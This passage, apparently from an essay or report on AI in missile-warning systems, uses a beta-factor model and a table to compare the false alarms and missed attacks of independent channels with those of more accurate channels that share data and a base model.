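A country could spend heavily on separate channels and end up with a worse warning system. Suppose it can choose between two pairs of channels. The channels in the first pair are independent, but each errs in 1 percent of cases. The channels in the second pair share data and a base model, but each errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, and 5 percent of those errors have a common cause that makes both channels err.

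The independent channels err together once in 10,000 cases. Under the beta-factor model, the related channels do so about half as often. The table compares these two pairs with two others, assuming that each channel's error rate, and the share of its errors that come from a common cause, are the same for false alarms and missed attacks.

| Pair of channels | Joint false alarms per million quiet cases | Missed attacks per million, if both channels must report |
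|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with 1% errors | 100 | 19,900 |
| Related, each with 0.1% errors and a 5% common share | 51 | 1,949 |
| Related, each with 0.1% errors and a 20% common share | 201 | 1,799 |
| Independent, one with 0.1% errors and one with 1% | 10 | 10,990 |

The related pair with a 5 percent common share is better in both columns and misses only about a tenth as many attacks as the first pair. Independence isn't worth having for its own sake if it reduces accuracy this much.

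The related pair raises fewer joint false alarms only while the common share stays below about 10 percent. This break-even point is roughly the square of the independent channels' error rate divided by the related channels' error rate, so it would fall to about 1 percent if all the error rates were ten times lower. Better accuracy is therefore less able to make up for lost independence when errors are very rare, as they need to be in missile warning.

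Greater accuracy guarantees fewer joint false alarms only if the related channels err less than once in 10,000 cases. They would then err together less often than the independent pair even if they shared every error.

The case for the related pair is weaker when engineers don't know the common share. If they consider shares of 1, 5 and 30 percent equally likely, two of the three values favour the related pair, but its expected rate of joint false alarms is about 121 per million, higher than the independent pair's 100. More accurate models may also have a larger common share, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with GPT-5.4-mini.

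But the independent pair's advantage is uncertain too, because nobody can be sure that its channels are independent. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.02, the average among Knight and Leveson's programs, the pair would raise about 300 joint false alarms per million quiet cases. The related pair would then be better as long as its common share was no more than about 30 percent.

A country could instead combine one highly accurate trained channel with a simpler independent one, as in the last row of the table. That pair would raise only 10 joint false alarms per million quiet cases. It would miss more attacks than two accurate channels, because both channels must report an attack and the simpler one misses more.

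The simpler channel need not be perfectly independent. The mixed pair would still raise fewer joint false alarms than the related pair with a 5 percent common share if the simpler channel repeated no more than about 5 percent of the accurate channel's false alarms. If it repeated none of about 60 such false alarms, engineers could be 95 percent confident that it was within that limit. Collecting 60 would take a little over nine months at 6,500 events a month, provided both channels observed every event and someone established what had really happened. The result would apply to ordinary events, but not to a new kind of rocket that neither design team had considered.
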